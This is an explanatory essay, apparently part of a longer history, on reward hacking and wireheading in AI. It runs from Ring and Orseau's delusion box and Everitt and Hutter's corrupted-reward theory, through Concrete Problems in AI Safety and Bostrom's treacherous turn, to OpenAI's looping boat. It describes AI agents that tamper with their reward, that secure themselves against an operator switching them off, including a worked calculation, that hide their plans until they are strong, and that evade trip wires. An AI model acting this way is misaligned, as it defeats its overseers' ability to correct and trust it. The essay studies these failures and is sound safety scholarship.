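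The delusion box does not change the agent's code or utility function, so the arguments about Gandhi's pill don't apply. Ring and Orseau noted that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box either.

They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids the delusion box because its only task is learning, but people usually want machines to do other things. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) objected that the agent's utility function was too specialized to be a general answer.

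Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent may also be vulnerable to random noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built scaled-down versions of these agents that run in a web browser. Two of them sought entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their observations were. They fixated on a source of random noise and didn't explore, although a knowledge-seeking agent with a different formula explored normally. Ring and Orseau described their agent as maximizing the entropy of its inputs, so it would probably have had the same trouble in a world with real randomness.

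### Why a deluded agent would protect itself

Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Doing the intended task yields 0.6 per step, for a total discounted value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Building a delusion box takes one step without reward, after which the agent receives 1 per step. Those rewards would be worth 10 if they began immediately, so they are worth 9 when delayed by one step. The agent therefore builds the box, and would still do so if building it took four steps, but not if it took five.

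This assumes that nobody interferes. Suppose instead that an operator has a 5 percent chance of permanently switching the agent off after each step with the box on. The agent could also take three more unrewarded steps to remove that risk before turning the box on.

| Plan | Total at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 6.0 |
| Box, with no risk of being switched off | 9.0 |
| Box, with a 5 percent risk after each paid step | 6.2 |
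| Three extra steps to remove the risk, then the box | 6.6 |
| Box, with a 20 percent risk after each paid step | 3.2 |

At a risk of 5 percent, the agent still does slightly better by using the box than by honest work, and better yet if it secures itself first. At 20 percent, using the box unprotected is worse than honest work, but using it after three steps of preparation would still be better.

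Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion by making the agent mortal. Its code is stored in the environment, which can read or change it, but runs on an infinitely fast computer outside. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argued that both agents have the same optimal behavior, because with the delusion box on, the reinforcement-learning agent also receives 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 once it isn't.

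The equivalence depends on several assumptions. The code can take only two forms, the original or a "simpleton" that always performs the same action and sets its own reward to 0. If a damaged agent could still collect part of its reward, the equivalence would no longer be exact. Both agents also know the environment fully and look equally far ahead, and the reinforcement-learning agent keeps receiving true information about the world while the box falsifies its reward. Ring and Orseau expected learning agents to end up behaving in much the same way but didn't prove it.

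The reinforcement-learning agent is assumed to keep receiving true information, so it can falsify only its reward and still plan as well as before. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also use the box, but they have to replace their observations, which leaves them unable to see threats. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then delude itself.

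### Three repairs

At the same conference, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. This *value learner* has a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on what it has seen and done. It judges a possible future by its average utility across the pool, weighted by those probabilities. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. Whether the drone should value flying to the customer's home or office depends on where the customer is, and it should update when it finds out.

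But the agent's own actions can affect the evidence. If the home is easier to reach than the office, a drone with a poorly designed rule might do best by arranging to receive a message that the customer is at home. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of value-learning agents have this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small example with chess. An agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss. It is considering two utility functions, and both assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct one, which the agent gives a probability of ⅔, assigns −1 to a loss, while the wrong one assigns 1. On the agent's present beliefs, a loss is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it should prefer the neutral position.

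Now suppose the agent can also jam its reward sensor at 1. Under its learning rule, a reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so if the agent loses and jams the sensor, it will become certain of the wrong utility function, which values the loss at 1. A value learner that judges each possible future by the beliefs it would hold in that future will foresee this and lose on purpose.

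Hibbard's solution was to have the agent learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of the model instead of from the observations. In his main example, the environment has three hidden on-off switches that follow a regular pattern, with a 1 percent chance of a deviation at each step. The agent can normally observe two of them, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite its observations with any values.

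Hibbard proved that this agent won't overwrite its observations. With true observations it can work out the third switch every time. After missing one observation it is right 99 percent of the time, and if it keeps missing them, the errors build up until it is only guessing. False observations don't add to its utility, because the utility depends on the switch, not on what the agent observes.

Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this for examples, not for a broad class of agents. In a perfectly regular world, the agent would also have no reason to keep observing once its model was accurate. A larger difficulty is that the designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and the method fails if there are none. Everitt and Hutter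 added that matching may be very hard if the model is a neural network whose contents the designers can't read. They also pointed out that the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a badly chosen utility function of this kind could assign value directly to a jammed sensor.

Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, keeps the ordinary reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. They proved that with this change alone, the agent makes the same choices as a plain reinforcement-learning agent, so the protection comes from a restriction on its actions. The agent has two sets of beliefs, one about what reward it will observe in each state and one about which utility function is correct. It may take an action only if both sets give the same probabilities for the reward in every state the action could lead to.

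In the chess example, the agent predicts that if it jams its sensor and loses, it will certainly observe a reward of 1. But under its beliefs about the utility function, a reward of 1 after a loss has a probability of only ⅓. The predictions disagree, so the restriction rules out jamming the sensor. The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to list the ways of tampering with a sensor.

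Everitt and Hutter proved that under this restriction, the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over every state s and utility function u, B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to s, and C(u) is the agent's present probability for u. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. It can still learn from rewards when they arrive, but it can't choose an action because it expects the action to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. They compared this to opening a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anybody's estimate of whether there is milk, although seeing milk should, and tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

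They tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states. The plain reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restriction limited the other agent to the states in which its sensor worked.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer tasks for future work. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree exactly whenever the sensor is sound, and they had only partial suggestions for achieving this. Some tampering can pass the test. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 goes undetected. The agent has no incentive to jam its sensor this way, but it could do so by accident.

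A harder problem is a utility function that values a high reading on the sensor. Every reward the agent receives is consistent with that function, whether or not the sensor is sound, so experience can't rule it out. Everitt and Hutter hoped that the agent could start by assigning such functions a probability too low to matter.

### Rewards that can be wrong for any reason

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, took a broader view. They started from the standard model of reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. They then distinguished the *true reward* R(s), which reflects what the designer wants in state s, from the *observed reward* R̂(s), which the agent receives. A *corruption function*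 C connects the two:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)).

One example in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. The agent sees only the observed reward R̂, but its performance depends on the true reward R. The paper measures performance by *regret*, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for someone who knows all the facts.

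The definition also covers a badly written reward function, such as the one in OpenAI's boat-racing game, where C gives a high observed reward to a loop with a true reward of zero, so it includes both reward gaming and reward tampering. Treating them together is convenient for proofs but obscures the fact that they need different remedies, as Leike and colleagues pointed out a year later.

Everitt and colleagues first proved a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If the true rewards and the corruption can be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because every possible world has a counterpart in which each true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption differs so that the observations are the same. The table gives an example in which the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes.

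| What the robot does | Observed reward per step | True reward if the shower is corrupt | True reward in the mirror-image world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stands in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divides its time equally | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two true rewards in each row add up to 1, so any change that raises the robot's reward in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other. Always baking has a regret of 0 if the shower is corrupt and 0.6 in the mirror-image world, and always showering has the reverse. If the robot divides its time evenly between the two, its regret is 0.3 in both worlds, half the maximum. It can't do better because it can't learn from its observations which world it is in.

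This result isn't surprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledged, because unlimited corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. In practice, a designer has to assume something about how rewards can go wrong. Their next, less obvious result was that a reinforcement-learning agent can have nearly the worst possible regret even when only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

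The same is true of a more careful agent that maximizes its best estimate of the true reward. After exploring, it settles on whichever state looks best, and in some possible world that state is the corrupt one. Treating reward as evidence doesn't help if the only evidence about the shower comes from readings taken in the shower, where the sensor may be corrupted.

### Better evidence and weaker optimization

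One solution is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, which Everitt and colleagues named *decoupled* reinforcement learning. A robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful, or learn from stories what people value. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state provided it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q different places. With at most two corrupt states, five viewpoints are enough, because at least three of them, a majority, will be correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only one viewpoint per state, so it meets these conditions only if no reward that matters can be corrupt.

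The proof suits faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect the information the robot receives in the kitchen. It is less useful against bad judgment. If the people who evaluate the robot share a mistaken belief about showers, the robot will receive the same wrong information in every room, so a majority vote will also be wrong.

The other method requires no extra data. *Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016, means choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there.

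Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and at least a tenth of the states have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least a fifth have 0.8 or more, and so on. The best threshold is then about 0.97. At least 32 states pass it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3 percent. The agent's regret is therefore at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for an agent that goes straight to the highest reward. In general, if a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This limit rises quickly, to 0.19 when 1 percent of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10 percent are.

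Quantilization works only if legitimate ways of scoring well greatly outnumber the exploits. That may not be true where it matters most, and it wasn't when Sims's early creatures fell over instead of walking. Quantilization can also fail if the agent picks randomly among high-scoring policies instead of states, because most of those policies may be different routes to the same shower. Everitt and colleagues designed a general version that avoids this problem, but they called it impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every possible policy.

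### From ideal agents to trained ones

These results show what an agent would do if it compared all its options by predicted reward and knew it could tamper, but a trained agent may do neither. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, defended the study of ideal agents by arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to ideal reasoning. But they warned readers "not to over-interpret the implications of Bayesian results for practical agents".

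Even AIXI might not find the delusion box because, as Aslanides notes, it doesn't explore enough to guarantee the best behavior in the long run. Ring and Orseau's assumption about exploration is therefore a substantial one.

The inference is strongest for agents that plan. One of Aslanides's simulated agents planned six steps ahead as it searched a grid for a tile that dispensed reward. When a "self-modification" tile came within that range, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. From then on, everything it observed was maximally rewarding, and it did nothing useful again. The theory predicts this behavior, but the agent was a scaled-down version of the one the theory describes, so the match was nearly guaranteed.

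Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected the inference for most trained agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argued that reward shapes an agent's policy but need not become its goal. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind he had in mind, the learning rule changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ after an action a in a state s by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

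Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α is a small constant. The total reward R only sets the size of the change. The policy doesn't have to receive R as an input, predict it or represent it in any way.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action, which were presumably about trash. The robot later becomes clever enough to realize it could press the button itself. Turner saw no reason it would, because training had never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. If training had made the robot care about tidying up, it could also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a button-presser that left trash on the floor. This is the same argument as the one about Gandhi's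 pill, except that the goal comes from training instead of from a programmer.

One objection is that training selects for reward, so it should eventually produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replied that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as trash in the bin. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow automatically, but it could still be true, since an agent that pursued reward directly would also do well in training. Turner's expectation that other goals will form first is a conjecture about how networks learn. He conceded that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected trained agents to acquire reward as a weaker, secondary goal.

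Turner agreed that, with minor exceptions, AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever". He argued that this doesn't matter in practice, because he knew of no real training method that produces something like AIXI as it improves.

Critics replied that Turner had generalized from one family of algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued with him that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An agent that learns to predict reward and searches for plans with a high predicted total, as Aslanides's agent did, is directly pursuing reward. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with.

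The theory applies to a planning agent only if the agent's model includes the machinery that produces its reward and the agent values that machinery's output, like the version of Omohundro's chess machine that valued only its counter.

Turner's argument is also much weaker if the agent can tamper during training. He accepted that an agent that happened to press the button early on would become more likely to press it again, and he advised keeping the button away from the agent until it could understand the consequences. A simple learner with no foresight and no goal of getting reward can tamper by chance, as it can in the tomato-watering gridworld that DeepMind built in 2017. Reward gaming in general doesn't require foresight or such a goal either. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent didn't need to represent reward to ride in circles, because training strengthened circling each time it produced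 reward. If Turner is right, the danger from such agents depends mostly on which exploits they can reach while they are still learning, and a designer can partly control that.

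## Reward hacking in Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

Only a few specialists read the formal papers on delusion and wireheading, but many other people learned of the problem from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended the book, and that Bostrom had said his ideas were gaining ground at major technology companies. In 2016, a group of machine-learning researchers took up much the same problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but they called it reward hacking and wrote about ordinary machine learning instead of superintelligence.

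### Perverse instantiation and wireheading

Bostrom was concerned with what he called malignant failures, in which a machine far more capable than people causes human extinction. Krčah and Ofria could watch what their winning candidates did and then change the score, but nobody would survive a malignant failure to make such a correction.

One malignant failure is *perverse instantiation*, in which the machine achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. The philosopher John Danaher summarizes Bostrom's main example for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The programmers tell the machine to make people smile, and it paralyzes their facial muscles into a permanent grin, much like the surgically fixed smile in Yampolskiy's example. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with faces, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls facial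 muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centers.

Bostrom agreed with critics that such an intelligent machine would know what the programmers had meant, but replied that its goal would still be to make people smile. It might even use this knowledge to hide its plans. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, a machine has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and the sponsor is more pleased with every improvement. Then the machine becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it isn't yet strong enough to overcome resistance, it keeps the idea to itself. Bostrom called this change a *treacherous turn*.

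The book also describes wireheading, which a machine might do if its goal were to maximize its total future reward. It would seize its own reward circuit, hold the signal at the maximum, and use whatever resources it could get to keep it there. The IEET summary discusses this under *infrastructure profusion*, Bostrom's term for a machine that turns everything within reach into equipment for achieving its goal. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group in 2014, treats it as a case of perverse instantiation. Bostrom's wireheading machine satisfies its goal as written, just as the smile machine does, but it does so by altering its own reward signal rather than the people.

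General readers mostly heard about thought experiments. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) described a machine that makes paper clips and gets rid of people because they might switch it off, and another with the apparently safe goal of making humans smile. Grace pointed out that the idea is as old as the stories about genies and King Midas, and a commenter on her summary asked whether there was more information about such behavior in practice.

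The link between evolved circuits and AI safety is older than *Concrete Problems*. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, Bostrom briefly mentioned Layzell's evolved radio in the opening chapters of his book. A forum post, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, credits him with describing Thompson's tone circuit as well.

### One name for several failures

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. They thought talk of superintelligence could lead to imprecise speculation, and that researchers would get further by describing accidents as practical problems in current machine learning.

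Amodei and colleagues defined reward hacking as a problem in which the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They called this a generalization of wireheading. The paper is an early use of the term "reward hacking", though not necessarily the first, and is the one later researchers tend to cite.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distinguishes reward hacking from harmful side effects. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across the room causes a side effect, but it still moves the box. Reward hacking occurs when a robot gets its reward without doing the task, as when a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess.

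*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* takes its first example of reward hacking from computer security. A *buffer overflow* happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting whatever is stored next to it. An agent that found such a fault in its reward function could use it to give itself an enormous reward. According to the paper, from the agent's point of view, "this is not a bug, but simply how the ...". The agent has no list of approved methods to compare the exploit with, and neither did Sims's creatures when they gained energy from errors in his simulator.

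### Where faulty rewards come from

Amodei and colleagues named six sources of reward hacking. The first is *partially observed goals*. A robot cleaning an office can judge the office only by what it sees, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. Layzell's radio is an earlier case, because his equipment measured the circuit's output but not where the signal came from.

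In principle, a designer can write a correct reward even if the agent can't see everything. The reward has to depend on the agent's *belief state*, which consists of the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give to each possible state of the office after everything the agent has done and observed. If B(s) is the probability of state s and R(s) is its true reward, the agent receives

Σ B(s) R(s),

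summed over all the states. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each mess, sees five messes, and closes its eyes. A reward based on the current camera image rises from −5 to 0. A reward based on beliefs stays at −5, because closing one's eyes is no evidence that a mess has gone. Amodei and colleagues cited a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra for the underlying mathematics, but they added that a reward of this kind is often too hard to use, since it can depend on events from long before.

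A second source of reward hacking is *complicated systems*. Larger programs have more bugs, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that more complicated systems are likewise more likely to have a usable fault in the reward. If each part of a system independently has a 0.1 percent chance of containing such a fault, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent in a system of 100 parts and 63 percent in a system of 1,000. The overflow in Feldt's brake simulator was a fault of this kind. The paper's own example is Super Mario World, in which a player can run arbitrary code by pressing the right buttons. A 2014 "tool-assisted" recording, for which people work out the button presses in advance, proves that this is possible, but not that a learning agent would discover how to do it.

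Some rewards have to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether a room is tidy, and a designer may need a neural network to learn the concept from examples. Other researchers had shown that people can fool such networks with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that the network gives the wrong output. An agent searching for high reward might find such inputs on its own. If a learned reward is far too high in even one direction, a strong search can end up there. Murphy's playfun program, which learned from a recording what counted as winning, had a similar problem.

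*Goodhart's law* is the most familiar of the six. A designer notices that offices get cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, rewards it for using bleach, and finds it pouring bleach down the drain. Sims had the same problem when he rewarded speed as a proxy for walking and tall creatures scored well by falling over.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also describes *feedback loops*, in which a measure reinforces itself. Suppose an advertising program shows popular ads in larger type, and one of two equally good ads gets a few more clicks by chance. If the larger type lets that ad gain 10 percent on the other every day, its lead grows by a factor of 17 in 30 days. Eurisko's credit-taking rule H59 may have benefited from a similar loop. The label "hacking" doesn't fit the advertising program very well, because the program applies a fixed rule and doesn't search for exploits.

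The last source is *environmental embedding*. Reward has to be calculated by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, even when it is just the score in a board game. Theorists usually treat it as something the environment simply provides, but an agent that can act widely enough could tamper with the equipment that calculates it. People usually call this wireheading, and the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers did a crude version of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes this form as especially hard to prevent, and as most concerning when the reward depends on a person's judgment, because the agent would then have a reason to coerce or harm that person.

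### Ten proposed remedies

Amodei and colleagues proposed ten remedies, which they described as preliminary and didn't test. The older cases give some idea of how well each might work.

*Careful engineering* means testing the parts of the system that produce the reward, proving mathematically that the code meets its specification, and isolating the agent from its reward signal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that a small, very reliable core might keep the rest of an agent in order, much like Lenat's protected code in Eurisko.

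*Reward capping* limits how much reward an agent can earn. The dirt-collecting robot could turn 10 points into 200 by dumping its dirt, and a total cap of 10 points would remove that gain. A cap on each step would not, because the robot could keep earning for more steps, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that a designer might need to cap the total. But a robot that alters its sensor, or one that is rewarded for closing its eyes, still reaches the cap without cleaning.

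Bostrom had already raised another difficulty with limited goals. A machine that only has to make a million paper clips can never be certain that it has made them, so it always gains a little by making more or by counting again. This would matter for an ideal agent that had nothing else to do and lost nothing by checking, but it seems a remote concern for the systems Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

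With *multiple rewards*, the designer combines several measures, for example by using whichever is lowest, so an exploit has to fool all of them. This helps if the measures fail in different circumstances. But a rug over the dirt would fool both a camera and a visitor, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that some bad behavior would affect every measure at once.

The most ambitious proposal was to make the reward function an agent too. In most systems, the learner searches for weaknesses in a reward function that can't respond. An *adversarial reward function* would search for situations that the learner rates highly but a person would rate low. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images while another learns to detect them. The checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent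 it checks, though the paper didn't define "more powerful". The paper also suggested *counterexample resistance* for learned rewards. One way to get it is adversarial training, in which the designer trains a network on the inputs that fooled it.

A designer can also train the reward function in advance and then leave it fixed, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called *reward pretraining*. The function could be learned from examples of states with ratings, or through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from someone's behavior. The agent then can't influence what the function learns, but the function also can't improve after training. Reward hacking is still possible with a fixed function, since Murphy's program used an objective of this sort and paused Tetris.

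*Model lookahead* is for agents that plan. Once an agent has replaced its reward function, the original function no longer influences it, but the designer can give a negative reward for planning the replacement while the original is still in force. This turns the argument about Gandhi's pill into a training method, and it works only if the agent's model can represent the replacement of its reward function. *Variable indifference* would go further by making the agent ignore certain variables, so that it maximized reward without trying to affect the reward function or people's opinions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered this as a research goal and gave no general method for achieving it.

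*Adversarial blinding* would remove from the agent's internal representations information about how its reward is produced, so that the agent couldn't work out how to tamper with it. This might stop an agent that plans, but it would do little about blind search, which is how GenProg came to delete its answer files.

The tenth remedy was the *trip wire*, a weakness the designer deliberately leaves open and monitors. If the agent exploits it, the designer learns there is a problem and stops the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and do less obvious harm elsewhere. Ofria's digital organisms suggest that evading a check doesn't require a capable agent, since his filter inadvertently selected for organisms that hid their speed in the test. A designer who discards every agent that touches a trip wire and keeps training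 the others also selects for agents that avoid that particular wire.

Amodei and colleagues wanted more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box for experiments. A researcher can attach a box to any simulated world, but they preferred worlds in which one arises naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation where the agent can distort what it sees by bending the light around itself. They thought experiments would be valuable because work on the problem had been mainly theoretical. That was a fair description of wireheading research, but evolutionary computation had a long series of accidental experiments and very little theory.

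### What the citations supported

The bibliography of Concrete Problems in AI Safety lists 170 works, two of them from evolutionary computation: Bird and Layzell's paper on the radio and a 1997 paper by Thompson. Sims, Lenat, Feldt and Murphy are missing. Russell and Norvig's textbook is missing too, although its example of a robot that makes extra work for itself appears in the section on reward hacking. Peter Norvig gave detailed feedback on the paper, so the omission isn't necessarily due to ignorance of the book.

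"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered the theory of wireheading much better. It cited Ring and Orseau, Hibbard, Yampolskiy, Everitt and Hutter, and two papers by Dewey. It didn't cite Olds and Milner's rats, although Hibbard had written in 2013 that the delusion box was precisely analogous to them.

The most serious omission from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was the 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Amodei and colleagues considered the objection that cases of reward hacking have little in common and that each just reflects a designer's incompetence. They replied that general causes, such as partially observed goals, make the right objective hard to choose, so a researcher who addressed those causes could help many designers at once. The theorem was the best available example of such work. "Concrete Problems" did cite a later paper by Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning.

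The support for their main claims varied a great deal.

| Claim | Support cited |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms often find unexpected solutions that are formally correct | Two works on evolved circuits |
| Agents can gain by falsifying their own reward | Theoretical work, mostly on ideal agents |
| Feedback loops can distort what a system is meant to measure | Research on machine-learning systems, particularly ad placement |
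| Learning agents already use glitches to win video games | None |
| Reward hacking will become more common as agents and environments become more complex | None |

The word "often" in the first claim is stronger than the evidence cited for it. Both cited works came from research at one university, and Thompson's circuit did the task he had set. Sims's and Lenat's experiences would have supported the claim better. The second claim rests on mathematical arguments, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that Ring and Orseau "demonstrate reward hacking in a model environment", which could suggest that somebody had run an experiment.

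Dharna and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for their statement that deep reinforcement-learning agents routinely find loopholes in reward functions. But the paper contains only a passing remark about glitches in video games, without an example or a reference. The anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected themselves are better evidence for the statement.

Amodei and colleagues presented the last claim as a belief and gave two reasons for it. Reward hacking had turned up in many different fields, which suggested a general problem, and a more complex agent has more strategies to try and more code that might contain a fault. The first reason is evidence that the problem is widespread, but not that it is growing. The second supports expecting more *possible* exploits. How many cause trouble also depends on how well designers check their systems, and Amodei and colleagues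 conceded that designers of simple systems could usually correct such problems during development.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* separately predicted that reward hacking might become more severe when agents act over longer periods and have more complicated rewards. This prediction is more likely to be new knowledge. Evolved creatures with a few blocks and joints were already hacking their fitness functions in the 1990s, so the presence of reward hacking alone can't distinguish advanced systems from simple ones. To test either prediction, a researcher would have to keep the task and the faulty reward the same and vary the agent's ability. Hardly anyone did this for years, and *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reported that there had still been "little systematic work" on when reward hacking tends to occur.

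Reward hacking was useful as a single category because it let readers compare a robot that closes its eyes, an evolved radio and a wireheading agent, and ask whether they had a common remedy. For the most part they don't, as the cleaning robot's different tricks showed. Researchers still had to divide the category before they could do much with it.

### The boat in the lagoon

Most examples in the paper's section on reward hacking involve an imaginary robot. On December 21, 2016, OpenAI published a real case, written up by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had been training agents on games with Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents. One game was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for moving around the course. OpenAI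 assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. Clark and Amodei didn't say how many runs they averaged or who the human players were, so the 20 percent figure is only a rough guide, though the main result doesn't depend on it.

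This is reward gaming, because the boat did hit the targets and the game counted them correctly. Among the paper's six sources, it fits Goodhart's law best. The mechanism is nearly the same as in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment. One difference is that Randløv and Alstrøm designed their extra rewards for a learning agent, while OpenAI used a score written for human players, who would probably try to finish the race whatever the points were.

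Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could learn from demonstrations, since almost any person would try to complete the course. They also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. A third option was to train on many similar games, so that the agent could infer that finishing a race usually matters. But they noted that an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

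The boat soon became the standard illustration of reward hacking, probably because it is easy to understand. Anyone watching the clip can see that the boat isn't doing what it is supposed to do, whereas explaining the evolved radio requires some electronics. The agent also outscored people, so it hadn't failed through lack of skill at collecting points. The case came from a well-known laboratory, six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described the problem without an example from a modern learning agent.

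*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a formal paper from 2022, opens with the boat, then mentions the radio. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching text, includes a question for students about what the boat implies for self-driving cars and robots. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and failures involving AI, also lists the boat. It classifies the risk as occurring after deployment, although OpenAI was only running an experiment.

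Some retellings also change the explanation of what went wrong. In their article for DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This suggests that the agent had a sound reward for finishing the race until somebody added a bonus. In OpenAI's account, the score was the objective from the start.

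## Test environments and the split between gaming and tampering, 2017 to 2018

When Clark and Amodei described the boat race in December 2016, they suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training agents on such feedback, and one of their robots found a way to win approval without doing its task. In November 2017 a DeepMind team built small test environments with deliberate loopholes, so that anyone could measure how an agent behaved in them. In 2018 other researchers divided up the broad category that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called reward hacking.

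### Training on human judgments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training agents on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily define. The method has three parts, which run at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict the person's choices, and its output serves as the agent's reward.

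The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

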